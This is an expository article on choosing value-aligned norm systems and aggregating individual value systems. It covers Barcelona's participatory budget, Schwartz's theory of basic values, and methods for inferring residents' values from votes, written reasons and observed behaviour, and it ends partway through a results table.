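# Choosing a society's norms by its values, and combining many people's values into one system

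## What norm selection and value aggregation are

Norm selection is the problem of choosing, from a list of possible rules, the set that best serves a group's moral values. If the members disagree about those values, value aggregation comes first. This is the problem of combining their values into one set, with priorities among them, that can represent everyone. Both problems belong to the study of multi-agent systems, a branch of computer science, and draw on ethics and social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision.

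A city budget shows both problems. For 2020–2023, Barcelona let residents decide how to spend €30 million, and about 40,000 people took part. Residents put forward proposals, city technicians priced them, and residents voted. The city then went down each district's list from most votes to fewest, funding each proposal the remaining money could cover. In the district of Sants, which had €3.6 million, a park improvement came first with 3,351 votes and the renovation of a sports ground came second with 2,890. The sports ground cost €1.6 million, about 44% of the district's money.

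In *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023) examined how well the winning proposals in these votes fitted the city's values. They weighted each value by its share of municipal spending. Of the roughly €2,066 million Barcelona spent on areas they could tie to a value, €403 million went to social welfare and €28 million to sport, which gives weights of 0.195 and 0.014. The sports ground serves only sport, so it scores 0.014. A plan to replant a green space and renew a children's area, which the city did not fund, received 2,132 votes and would have cost a third as much. It serves both ecology and equality and scores 0.309, more than twenty times the sports ground's score. The proposals the city did fund in Sants received 60% of the highest vote total possible for the same money, and 24% of the highest possible value score.

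Choosing the proposals that best fit those weights uses the same calculation as norm selection, although a proposal such as renovating a sports ground is not a norm. Value aggregation becomes relevant when we ask whose values the weights represent. Here they are the government's, inferred from its spending, and Serramia and colleagues defend this choice because voters elected that government. A resident who cares more about sport than about security has no influence on the weights. Votes on the proposals don't solve this problem, because few residents vote. Paris runs one of the most successful schemes of this kind, and only 137,622 people, about 6.5% of residents, voted in 2023, according to Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*. They add that low turnout tends to favour wealthier citizens, and they propose to correct for it with a value system computed for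 the whole population.

### Norms and the societies that use them

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in a situation and chooses an action, such as a program, a robot or a person. An agent society is a group of agents whose actions affect one another. It may include software, people or both, as when a medical team works alongside a diagnostic system. Such societies need norms because agents pursuing their own goals sometimes harm others.

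Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, illustrate this with a small game. Agents walk from one point to another and sometimes find litter in the way. An agent can kick the litter aside, which is quick and may leave it in someone else's path, or carry it to a bin, which is slow. A norm settles which of these an agent may or must do. It has three parts:

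- a condition, such as "there is litter in front of you";
- an operator, which is obligation, permission or prohibition;
- an action, such as carrying the litter to a bin.

The game has three candidate norms to choose from. One permits agents to kick litter out of their way, another obliges them to bin litter that is in their way, and the third obliges them to bin all the litter they can see. Any set of these candidates is a norm system, and a system is sound if it has no conflicts or redundancies. Permission to kick litter conflicts with each duty to bin it, and the duty to bin all visible litter makes the narrower duty redundant, so a sound system in this game contains at most one norm.

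The decision maker supplies the candidate norms and should already find each one acceptable on its own. Optimisation only selects from these candidates, so it cannot find a good norm that was left off the list.

### Values as judgements of actions

Fairness, security and respect are words, and a program cannot test a rule against a word. The way out, which goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, is to describe a value by how actions measure up to it. For a value $v$ and an action $a$, Serramia and colleagues use two judgement functions, each giving a number from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The first, $\alpha^+_v(a)$, rates doing the action. The second, $\alpha^-_v(a)$, rates not doing it. For the litter game, with the values of civility and timeliness, they propose these numbers:

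| Action | Civility: doing it | Civility: not doing it | Timeliness: doing it | Timeliness: not doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin the litter in the way | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bin all visible litter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Kick the litter aside | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Two numbers are needed because one is not always the other with its sign changed. Binning someone else's litter is praiseworthy, but walking past it is not wrong, so the number for walking past is zero. Philosophers call acts that are good to do but not wrong to omit supererogatory. A single number could not distinguish them from duties, and the difference bears on whether an obligation is the right kind of norm.

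One condition ties the two functions together:

$$\alpha^+_v(a) \cdot \alpha^-_v(a) \le 0$$

The condition rules out a positive product, so the same value cannot make an action praiseworthy both to do and to skip. It also cannot condemn both. That seems harmless for litter but less so elsewhere. For example, someone whose two friends have fallen out may find that testifying and keeping silent are both disloyal. The model cannot represent this kind of dilemma within a single value, though it can represent clashes between values, as the table shows.

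A value system consists of several values, each with its judgement functions, and some statement of which values matter more. Serramia and colleagues use a ranking that allows ties. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a grade between 0 and 1 for every pair of values, with 0.5 for indifference, so a person can prefer environmental protection to economic development at 0.75. Priorities also change with circumstances. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who normally puts freedom above safety but may reverse the two in a pandemic. It therefore ties every value system to a context and the alternatives available in it.

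### Sharing a value without sharing its interpretation

Two mourners at a funeral can rank their values identically, with respect first, and still disagree about what to wear. One comes from a Western culture where wearing black shows respect and not wearing it shows disrespect. The other comes from an Asian culture that favours white.

The example appeared earlier in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018), which used a norm of wearing dark clothes at funerals to show how a norm promotes a value, and noted in a footnote that dress conventions differ between cultures. Four years later, Lera-Leri and colleagues built on that footnote to define a value interpretation as one person's pair of judgement functions for a value. People who share the label "respect" can therefore have functions that give different numbers.

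This is why ordinary methods for combining rankings are not enough here. Suppose the first mourner rates wearing black at 1 and the second rates it at −1. Their rankings of values are identical, so a voting rule has no disagreement to resolve, and respect ranks first. Averaging their judgements gives 0, a version of respect in which wearing black is irrelevant, which neither mourner holds. Abia Alonso and colleagues see the same danger with security, which some people associate with gun control and others with owning a gun for self-defence. They suggest combining interpretations only where the differences are small. Where people hold opposite views, one remedy is to split the label, such as into "public security" and "personal security", and let people rank the two separately.

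*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that each value has a consensus reading that fits everyone's intuitions acceptably well, and that people differ only in their priorities. This makes people much easier to compare, since they are all ranking the same things. The assumption is probably fine for road safety, but not for the funeral, where the whole disagreement is about meaning.

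### Adding up values that may have no common unit

Most of these methods choose the norm system with the highest total score. Each value has a weight, and each norm has a promotion degree for each value, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far the norm serves or harms that value. The total is found by multiplying each promotion degree by the value's weight and adding the results over all the norms in the system and all the values.

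In the litter game, Serramia and colleagues rank civility above timeliness and give them weights of 2 and 1. The duty to bin litter in one's way promotes civility by 0.4 and harms timeliness by 0.5, so it scores 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. This duty is chosen because the duty to bin all visible litter (0.5 and −1) scores 0 and permission to kick (−1 and 1) scores −1.

The weights make a unit of civility worth exactly two units of timeliness, but the society in the example only ranked civility above timeliness. A formula supplied the 2, and Serramia and colleagues grant that no such formula is universally right. Other weights that respect the same ranking can lead to different norms. If timeliness keeps a weight of 1, a civility weight between 1 and 1.25 gives every candidate a score below zero, so the best course is to enact nothing. Between 1.25 and 5, the narrower duty scores highest. Above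 5, the best choice is to require agents to clean up everything in sight.

Values are incommensurable when they have no common unit for weighing gains in one against losses in another. A weighted sum assumes that such a unit exists and that the weights express it. If civility and timeliness are incommensurable, the weight of 2 cannot be a good or bad estimate, because there is nothing to estimate. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper on language models, describes value pluralism as the view that several irreducible values can conflict with no master value above them. This view leaves open whether people can still trade one value off against another at some rate, so a pluralist need not accept incommensurability. Philosophers disagree about how widespread incommensurability is.

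The 2018 paper by Serramia and colleagues lets an authority leave two values unranked when it cannot tell which matters more or whether they matter equally. The paper calls such values incomparable. Its method still needs a number for every value, so it adds a random amount to each. This prevents ties, but chance can then make a moral judgement that the authority had declined to make, namely which of the two values counts for more.

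With sums, many mediocre norms that each do a little for minor values can also outscore a single norm that serves the value people care about most. Some of the same researchers, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, came to dislike this, and in *Value-aligned AI* they recommend working from the ranking directly, without weights.

### How the research developed

In *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017) had in mind sites like Madrid's participation portal, which then hosted more than two thousand proposals. They selected norms mainly by coverage and cost, where a broad norm covers the narrower ones it makes redundant. In their example of an airport border, free passage costs nothing, passport registration costs 2 and the budget is 5, and one version of the method picks free passage. If free passage instead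 costs 6, because neighbouring countries would object, the method picks registration. The paper adds moral values near the end as a third criterion, and a norm could support a value but not harm it.

In 2018 Serramia and colleagues made values the main contribution and let norms count against values as well as for them. The change matters more than their own example shows. When norms could only add to the score, the best answer at the airport was free passage plus a form for some travellers. Once the form counts against free movement, which this society ranks above safety, it lowers the total, and free passage alone should score highest. The 2018 paper still gives the two-norm answers.

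These papers took the society's value system as given. In 2022, Lera-Leri and colleagues instead computed a consensus value system from individual ones by finding the system closest to everybody's. Abia Alonso and colleagues still described this as the only published method for the job in 2025. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) replaces the single consensus with several, each for a group of people within the society. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020) had already offered a way to choose norms without weights.

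### The order of the work

Abia Alonso and colleagues take the first three steps below from earlier work by Enrico Liscio and others, who call them value inference. The remaining steps come from the selection papers.

1. Identify the values that matter in the context. Security belongs in a discussion of traffic planning; tradition probably does not.
2. Estimate each person's value system: their priorities and, unless one reading of each value suits everyone, their interpretations. If a label turns out to hide opposed meanings, go back and split it.
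3. Combine the individual systems into one consensus value system, or into several.
4. Draw up the candidate norms and mark which pairs conflict or overlap.
5. Score how far each norm promotes or harms each value. The consensus may need converting first, since the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues produces graded comparisons between pairs of values and the 2023 selection method expects a ranking.
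6. Select the sound norm system that fits the value system best, with weights or without them.
7. Decide whether to enact it at all, or to let the agents settle on norms among themselves.

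## Choosing the list of values: Schwartz's theory and its rivals

A designer first needs a list of values, either taken from psychology or made for the purpose. Designers who take one from psychology usually choose the theory of basic human values by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of research on personality in different cultures, found 34 articles that used Schwartz's theory and 10 that used a rival, moral foundations theory.

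### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz defines a value as a goal that guides a person's life across many situations. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) derives ten values from three needs that every society must meet: biological needs, coordination between people, and group survival. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, since people who never restrain their impulses can't live together for long. The table lists the ten values in their order around a circle, alongside the narrower values from a later list.

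| Value | Goal | Narrower values in the list of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Same |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Same |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Same |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (public image) |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
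| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking expectations | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Universalism sits next to self-direction, completing the circle, and conformity and tradition share a wedge. The order depends on how well two values can be pursued together. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, so stimulation is opposite tradition. Power and achievement are neighbours because one action, such as winning a promotion, can serve both.

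Two axes sum up the oppositions. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

Schwartz compares the circle of values to the colour wheel, where any division into named colours is a matter of convenience. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the circle into 19 values instead of ten, because some of the ten combined things that behave differently. It cites a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for societal security strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security didn't predict it. The paper's test on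 6,059 people in ten countries supported treating all 19 values as distinct.

### The questionnaires

In Schwartz's first questionnaire, people rate abstract values such as equality or wealth, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7. This worked less well with teenagers and people with little schooling. The later Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes a person, for instance someone to whom it is important never to annoy anyone, and respondents mark how similar that person is to them. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, compares four versions:

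| Questionnaire | Items | Minutes | Average reliability, ten values | Samples where all ten values were distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | 10–20 | 0.61 | 30% |
| PVQ40 | 40 | 4–8 | 0.64 | 44% |
| PVQ21 | 21 | 2–5 | 0.57 | 79% |
| PVQ-RR (for the 19 values) | 57 | 4–8 | 0.77 | 80% |

Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when a person's answers about the same value agree with one another. The 79% makes the PVQ21 look better than it is, because it comes from the European Social Survey, whose samples all exceed 1,000 people and come from fairly rich countries. Values separate more easily in large samples and in richer countries. According to Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), another statistical method could separate only seven of the PVQ21's ten values. A designer who takes priorities from the European Social Survey may therefore have about seven usable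 values.

People rate the values one at a time instead of ranking them. Schwartz chose ratings partly because ranking forces people to compare values they may experience as incommensurable, such as health and social order. Researchers then usually turn the ratings into priorities, which compares the values anyway.

### How well the circle holds across cultures

The 1994 paper used data from 25,863 people, most of them teachers and students, in 97 samples from 44 countries. The openness–conservation axis appeared in 96 of the samples and the other axis in 94. The arrangement of the ten individual values was much less stable. All ten were distinct in only 29% of samples, and only ten samples matched the predicted circle exactly. Most of the mismatches were neighbouring values merging, which is expected if the values form a continuum. The match was better in Western countries than in the Far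 East and South America.

Schwartz and Cieciuch analyzed answers to the newer questionnaire from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and found all 19 values in the predicted order when they pooled the groups. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also measured the 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China. But humility reached an acceptable reliability in only 4 of the 49 groups. In more than half of those groups, the original model for achievement and the two kinds of power did not fit well, and the fit tended to be worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less where people struggle to get by. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match the predicted circle on one of its two dimensions.

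Neighbouring groups of values can correlate negatively, so the claim that they are compatible is also weaker than it sounds. *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018) combined 376 samples from 104 countries, with about 467,000 responses. Opposite groups of values correlated negatively in every sample, as the theory predicts. Openness to change and self-transcendence, which are neighbours, also correlated negatively in nearly all of them.

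Some of the negative correlation between values comes from how the scores are calculated. Researchers subtract each person's average rating from their scores, to correct for people who rate everything highly, so a high score on some values requires low scores on others. If the four groups of values had equal weight and equal spread, their average correlation would be −1/3 whatever people answered. Without the correction, almost all the correlations become positive, even between opposing values, although their order from highest to lowest stays similar.

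The differences between countries are harder to dismiss. In poorer countries, Schwartz's circle of values flattens towards a line, with personal interests at one end and both concern for others and support for the established order at the other. A designer there can't assume that people who value universalism also value self-direction.

### What a designer can take from it

The first benefit is a vocabulary that has held up in some tests for gaps. Researchers in 18 countries added values they thought were missing, but Schwartz reports in *Basic Human Values* that none of them amounted to a new basic value. Spirituality was a candidate for an eleventh basic value, but it formed a distinct group in only 42% of the 1994 samples. That is a reason to leave it out of a universal list, though a hospice or a religious school might still need it.

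A designer can also use the circle to see where to expect conflict. Security and self-direction are on opposite sides, so if a curfew scores well on both, the scores are worth checking. Someone may have scored it carelessly. But high scores on both aren't necessarily a mistake, because the circle describes the goals people pursue, while the scores concern one particular rule, which may be a rare norm that serves both values.

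In surveys of the 49 groups, caring for people close to oneself typically came first, with a median of 0.79 above a person's own average rating. Tradition was 0.72 below the average, and the two kinds of power were lower still. Schwartz and Cieciuch warn against comparing these averages between groups, because the same answer may not indicate the same strength of feeling everywhere. Comparing how the groups rank the values is safer.

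The scores also can't be used directly as weights in a sum, because tradition would have a weight of −0.72 and a norm would gain points by harming it. Adding a constant to every score removes the negative numbers, but the trade-offs then depend on the constant. Caring counts 2.9 times as much as tradition if the designer adds 1.5 and 1.7 times as much if the designer adds 3, and the survey provides no basis for choosing between them.

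### What moves people and what is right

Schwartz set out to describe human motivation, so his list includes dominance over other people. Someone choosing norms for a society probably doesn't want to promote dominance, however many residents are motivated by it. The ratings also reflect what respondents want for themselves rather than what they want for society, so a respondent who rates power highly may well favour rules that keep it from everyone else.

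What motivates an attitude may not justify it, as the European Social Survey of 2002–03 illustrates. More than 35,000 people rated their agreement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. As Schwartz expected, agreement correlated with universalism and hedonism, and disagreement with tradition and conformity. These correlations support his theory as psychology, but they don't show which side is right. A designer who used them to decide what the value of tradition supports would be building the respondents' attitudes into the norms.

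The list also doesn't link values to actions. Schwartz distinguishes values from norms because values are abstract and norms concern particular actions. The list therefore gives no judgement functions for "universalism", and someone must still decide whether that value supports a congestion charge.

### Turning a label into something computable

One way to link values to policy options is to label the reasons people give for their choices. The Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked citizens to divide votes among energy policies and explain their choices. In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), five annotators labelled 50 of these explanations with an adapted version of Schwartz's values. A program can then connect each labelled value with the option the citizen chose. But the labels don't measure how strongly that option serves the value, and a citizen may cite a value in support of a policy that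 would damage it.

Language models can do this kind of labelling, so they can help test whether the vocabulary suits artificial agents. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) used 1,000 short Russian texts, each with a Schwartz value that two models had jointly selected. Two people then independently chose the main value in each text. At least one of them agreed with the models on 95% of the texts, and both did on 61%. The two people agreed with each other on only 62%, where chance would give about 10%. So the models can use the vocabulary, but even human readers have trouble telling its values apart. A program that must assign exactly one value to each text will often have to choose between two defensible answers.

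A second way is to have people compare options instead of relying on text. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) treat a value as only a label until it has a grounding, which is an ordering of the options in a particular domain by how well they serve the value. Their domain was train travel, where the options are routes. A function $A_v$ gives each route a number, which is higher the better the route serves value $v$. They fit this function to people's answers about which of two routes serves the value better. The method isn't tied to Schwartz's list, but it could supply the groundings that the list lacks. For example, people could compare two traffic plans by universalism without defining the word.

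### Moral foundations and lists from people's own words

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, starts from moral judgement. Its best-known version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In part of its standard questionnaire, people rate how relevant considerations such as whether someone suffered are to deciding if an act is right or wrong. The list doesn't include ambition or pleasure, so it is closer than Schwartz's to what a norm designer means by a value. But it still describes what people condemn and approve, and it is as general as Schwartz's. For example, it has no obvious place for the timeliness of the litter game.

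In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023), Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues consider general lists of values not specific enough for practical applications, and object that experts draw them up without involving the people affected. Abia, Serramia and Alonso also prefer a list made for the context, noting that benevolence rarely matters when someone is deciding what to eat.

In 2021, Liscio and others proposed Axies, a method for making such lists. Annotators read people's written opinions on one topic, and software picks each new opinion to differ from those they have already seen. Each annotator notes the values they find. The annotators then meet and merge their notes into one list.

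To test Axies, six annotators used it to make lists of values for two topics, COVID-19 measures and sustainable energy, and two policy experts and 72 crowd workers evaluated the lists against Schwartz's. Liscio and his co-authors found that the specific lists were more suitable for labelling opinions, and that the results did not depend on who had applied the method. The first finding is unsurprising, because a list made from opinions about energy ought to fit opinions about energy. The experiment did not test whether such a list also leads to better norms.

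A specific list has drawbacks, too. Unlike Schwartz's, it has no circle showing which values are likely to conflict and no decades of surveys behind it, and a city that makes one list for energy and another for housing can't easily compare them. Axies also gives residents a smaller role than its rationale suggests. Liscio and colleagues concede that it uses what people have written but leaves a small group of experts to identify the values in it.

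### Choosing a list and spotting a bad one

For a single decision, such as a traffic plan, it makes sense to begin with participants' own words and then use Schwartz's circle to look for gaps. If nobody has mentioned conservation values, the residents may not care about them, or the people who do may not have written in. A general list is the better starting point when the norms must cover many areas of life, or when the designer needs to use existing survey data.

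Overlapping values distort the total by counting one concern twice. Suppose a norm promotes both tradition and conformity by 0.6, a rival promotes self-direction by 0.8, and all three values have a weight of 1. The first norm wins by 1.2 to 0.8. If tradition and conformity are really one value in this setting, the first norm should score 0.6 and lose. A designer can look for pairs of values that give nearly the same scores to every candidate norm, and ask whether anyone can describe a case where they would differ. Longer lists make the problem worse. With equal weights, universalism has 10% of the total weight in the list of ten values, but its three parts together have 3/19, or about 16%, in the list of 19. Hedonism falls from 10% to about 5%, even if people value pleasure as much as before.

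Gaps in a list of values become apparent when people can't find a label for what they want to say. Some annotators for *CIVICS* (2024), a dataset for studying values in language models, struggled to find a suitable label in the initial set. The project let them apply several labels to a text, which helps when a concern falls between two values but not when it falls outside all of them. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) addresses the problem more directly. Its participants complete the PVQ21 once, then, for each question, choose from a list of values made for that question and add any that are missing.

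The hardest fault to see is a label with two opposed meanings, and a finer list doesn't necessarily help. Schwartz's split between personal and societal security would leave the gun owner and the supporter of gun control on the same side, if both are thinking of their own safety. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have a measure that can expose the problem, which they call coherence. For each person, take the share of their comparisons that the shared grounding gets right, then average over everyone:

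$$\text{coherence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\text{comparisons by person } j \text{ that the grounding gets right}}{\text{all comparisons by person } j}$$

If the two mourners from the funeral judge the same pairs of outfits by respect and always give opposite answers, no shared grounding can score above 0.5. In larger groups, the average can hide this kind of split. Coherence is 0.8 when ten people each disagree with the grounding on a fifth of their comparisons, and also when eight people always agree with it and two always disagree. The first group may only be answering a little carelessly, while the second contains two people who mean something else by "respect", so the designer needs to check how often each person agrees with the grounding as well as the average.

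## Finding out what each person values

After listing the values, the second step of value inference is to find out how each person ranks and interprets them. Mistakes in this step are hard to spot after aggregation. In an example from Liscio and colleagues, software estimates that the values of Amber, a participant in a consultation on COVID-19 rules, are far from society's. Amber may really be unusual, but it's also possible that the list lacks a value she cares about, or that the software misread what she did or miscalculated society's values.

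### Questionnaires, choices, reasons and behaviour

The most direct way to learn someone's priorities is to ask. Questionnaires such as Schwartz's are inexpensive, but Liscio and colleagues object that the answers are often incomplete and hypothetical, and don't reflect real behaviour. Questionnaires also reveal little about how respondents interpret each value. For example, a high score for security doesn't show whether the respondent is thinking of gun control or gun ownership.

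Questions about particular actions can help with interpretation, but they are easy to misuse. Lera-Leri and colleagues built value systems for 34 countries from the European Values Study, a large survey, using two values, religiosity and permissiveness. In Spain, 40% of people called religion important, so religiosity got a grade of 0.40 against permissiveness. For the judgement functions, they used what religious and non-religious respondents thought of divorce and of gay parents. Religious Spaniards mildly accepted divorce, so religiosity got a judgement of 0.20 on it. Taken literally, this means that divorce promotes religiosity in Spain. Probably, many religious Spaniards accept divorce for reasons unrelated to religion. Lera-Leri and colleagues meant this as a simplified illustration, but any survey that asks religious people what they think, instead of what they think religion requires,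 can mislead in the same way.

Someone must also decide which value each survey question measures. To turn World Values Survey answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used five language models to match questions to values. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity. Friendship sounds more like benevolence, so agreement among models is weak evidence that a match is correct.

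Choices show what people will give up in a concrete situation, but not why. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both or neither.

Written reasons can show why a person prefers an option. They also show how the person connects a value to that option, which is part of interpreting the value. But a text can name a value without supporting it. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a language model to rate generated answers on Schwartz's 19 values, and instructs it to ignore the names of values and rate only what the text recommends. People also write a great deal without being asked. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes earlier work that built value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users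 from 11.4 million comments and found that differences between users' profiles were associated with how much they disagreed.

People's behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes, involves real trade-offs and can be observed without asking them questions, but it is the hardest evidence to interpret.

### The energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân

The municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held its energy consultation in April and May 2020. Each of the 1,376 participants had 100 points to divide among six options and could write a reason for each option they supported. Together, 876 of them wrote 3,229 reasons.

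Four annotators found 18 values in the reasons. Liscio and colleagues kept the five that came up at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. They counted a value as relevant to an option if it came up in at least 20 reasons for that option.

| Policy option | Average points | Relevant values |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | All five |
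| Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | All five |
| The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness, leadership, cooperation |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Cost-effectiveness, nature |
| Energy storage | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness, nature, self-determination |
| Become a major energy supplier | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness, nature, cooperation |

The simplest way to estimate a resident's priorities uses only the points. Each value's score is the total that the resident gave to the options it is relevant to:

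$$U(v) = \sum_{o} VO(v,o)\, c_o$$

Here $c_o$ is the number of points for option $o$, and $VO(v,o)$ is 1 if value $v$ is relevant to that option and 0 otherwise. Suppose a resident gives the options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points, in the order of the table. Then cost-effectiveness scores 100, nature 90, leadership and cooperation 80 each, and self-determination 70.

This method rules out most rankings of the values before anyone makes a choice. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it always comes first or ties for first. Leadership can never rank above cooperation, because every option that counts towards leadership also counts towards cooperation. Self-determination can never rank above nature, for the same reason. The two most popular options received more than half of the points, but they count towards all five values, so those points don't help to rank the values. Much of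 the problem comes from the cut-off of 20. Reasons for letting the municipality lead mentioned leadership 349 times and self-determination 35 times, but the method treats both as equally relevant to that option.

### When choices and reasons disagree

Liscio and colleagues compared this method with four that use the written reasons. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that people who value something treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. If a value influenced a choice, the resident's explanation should mention it. The four methods are:

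- Count mentions. Ignore the points and rank values by how often the resident's reasons mention them.
- Break ties. Start from the ranking based on points. If two values tie and the reasons mention only one of them, put that one first.
- Correct the choices. If a reason mentions a value but omits one that the points ranked higher, stop counting the omitted value for that option.
- Compare options. If a resident justifies one option by leadership and another by self-determination, count each value only for the option it justified.

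Suppose the resident above explains the 40 points for "residents do it themselves" purely by self-determination. Correcting the choices removes the other four values from that option, so each loses 40 points. The scores become 70 for self-determination, 60 for cost-effectiveness, 50 for nature, and 40 each for leadership and cooperation. One written reason moves self-determination from last place to first. This correction infers a lot from what the resident left out. A resident may leave out cost because it doesn't matter to them, or because it seems too obvious to write down.

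To test the methods, two evaluators who knew the consultation read residents' points and reasons and judged which of two values each resident ranked higher. Both evaluators judged 269 of the same comparisons and agreed on 122 (45%), giving a kappa of 0.247, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The best method compares options, then corrects the choices, then breaks ties. Where the evaluators agreed, it matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as points alone did, and counting mentions did almost as well.

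These results favour using written reasons, but the test was easy for methods that use them. The method based on points could produce few rankings, and the evaluators read the same reasons that the other methods used. Nobody asked the residents whether the rankings were right. The evaluators' disagreement suggests that a few sentences and a division of points often aren't enough to tell how someone ranks two values.

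The choice of method changes which values rank highest across the municipality. On average, leadership came first when Liscio and colleagues counted mentions, but at the bottom, close to self-determination, when they used points. The best method put cost-effectiveness and nature at the top. According to VNG (2020), the association of Dutch municipalities, a citizens' forum that drew on the same consultation recommended five principles, including self-determination for local communities, doing things together, and a fair distribution. Cost-effectiveness was not among the five. The forum was advising the council, not measuring individual priorities, so its list doesn't refute the computed one. Still, the forum recommended fairness, which isn't among the five values that Liscio and colleagues ranked.

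The best method also gives each resident a personal version of the table, which Lera-Leri and colleagues treat as that person's value interpretation. This version can't capture much, because everyone starts with the same 21 links between values and options, and the corrections only delete links, leaving about 16 on average. A resident who sees a connection that few others mentioned can't add it. There are no negative links either, so the table can't show that someone thinks large-scale generation spoils the landscape.

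### Asking residents to settle the disagreement

A mismatch between points and reasons may be genuine, or software may have misread the reasons. Liscio and colleagues proposed that an AI agent should go back to the residents with the largest mismatches and ask whether it had labelled their reasons correctly. They tested this in a simulation, with existing annotations in place of residents' replies. A language model started with labelled reasons from 10% of the residents and received those of 39 more residents in each round.

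Choosing the residents with the largest mismatches worked no better than choosing residents at random. With either approach, the model came close to its best performance after seeing about 30% of the reasons. Part of the problem may be the measure of mismatch, the Kemeny distance, which for five values runs from 0 for identical rankings to 20 for opposite ones. If a resident's reasons mention none of the values, all five tie, which puts them at a distance of 10 from any strict ranking, above the average of 8 in the data. The strategy therefore tends to pick people who wrote little, even if nothing they wrote contradicts their choices.

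The simulation could only correct labels. It didn't test what happens when residents can see their estimated ranking and dispute it or change their points.

### Learning values from behaviour

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues estimate values from what an agent does. They describe behaviour as a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of situations and actions such as a car journey. For each value $v_i$, an alignment function $A_{v_i}(\tau)$ scores the trajectory, as in their study of train travel. Agent $j$ combines the values with weights that can't be negative:

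$$A_j(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\, A_{v_i}(\tau)$$

For example, a route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the weighted totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway even though it is slower.

The program first learns what each value means. Experts compare pairs of trajectories by one value at a time and say how much better one is:

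$$y = \frac{e^{A_v(\tau)}}{e^{A_v(\tau)} + e^{A_v(\tau')}}$$

A $y$ of 0.5 means the trajectories serve the value equally well. Comparing the city route with the motorway gives 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. A neural network then learns alignment functions that reproduce these numbers. The functions have to capture how much better one route is, not just which one is better, because the program later adds the values together.

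The program then learns the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. It tries some weights, works out how an agent with those weights would act, and adjusts them until that agent takes each action in each situation about as often as the observed agent does.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents in two settings. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving people at all costs). In Roadworld, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

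| Result | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly with learned meanings and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Largest average error in a weight | 0.002 | 0.22 |
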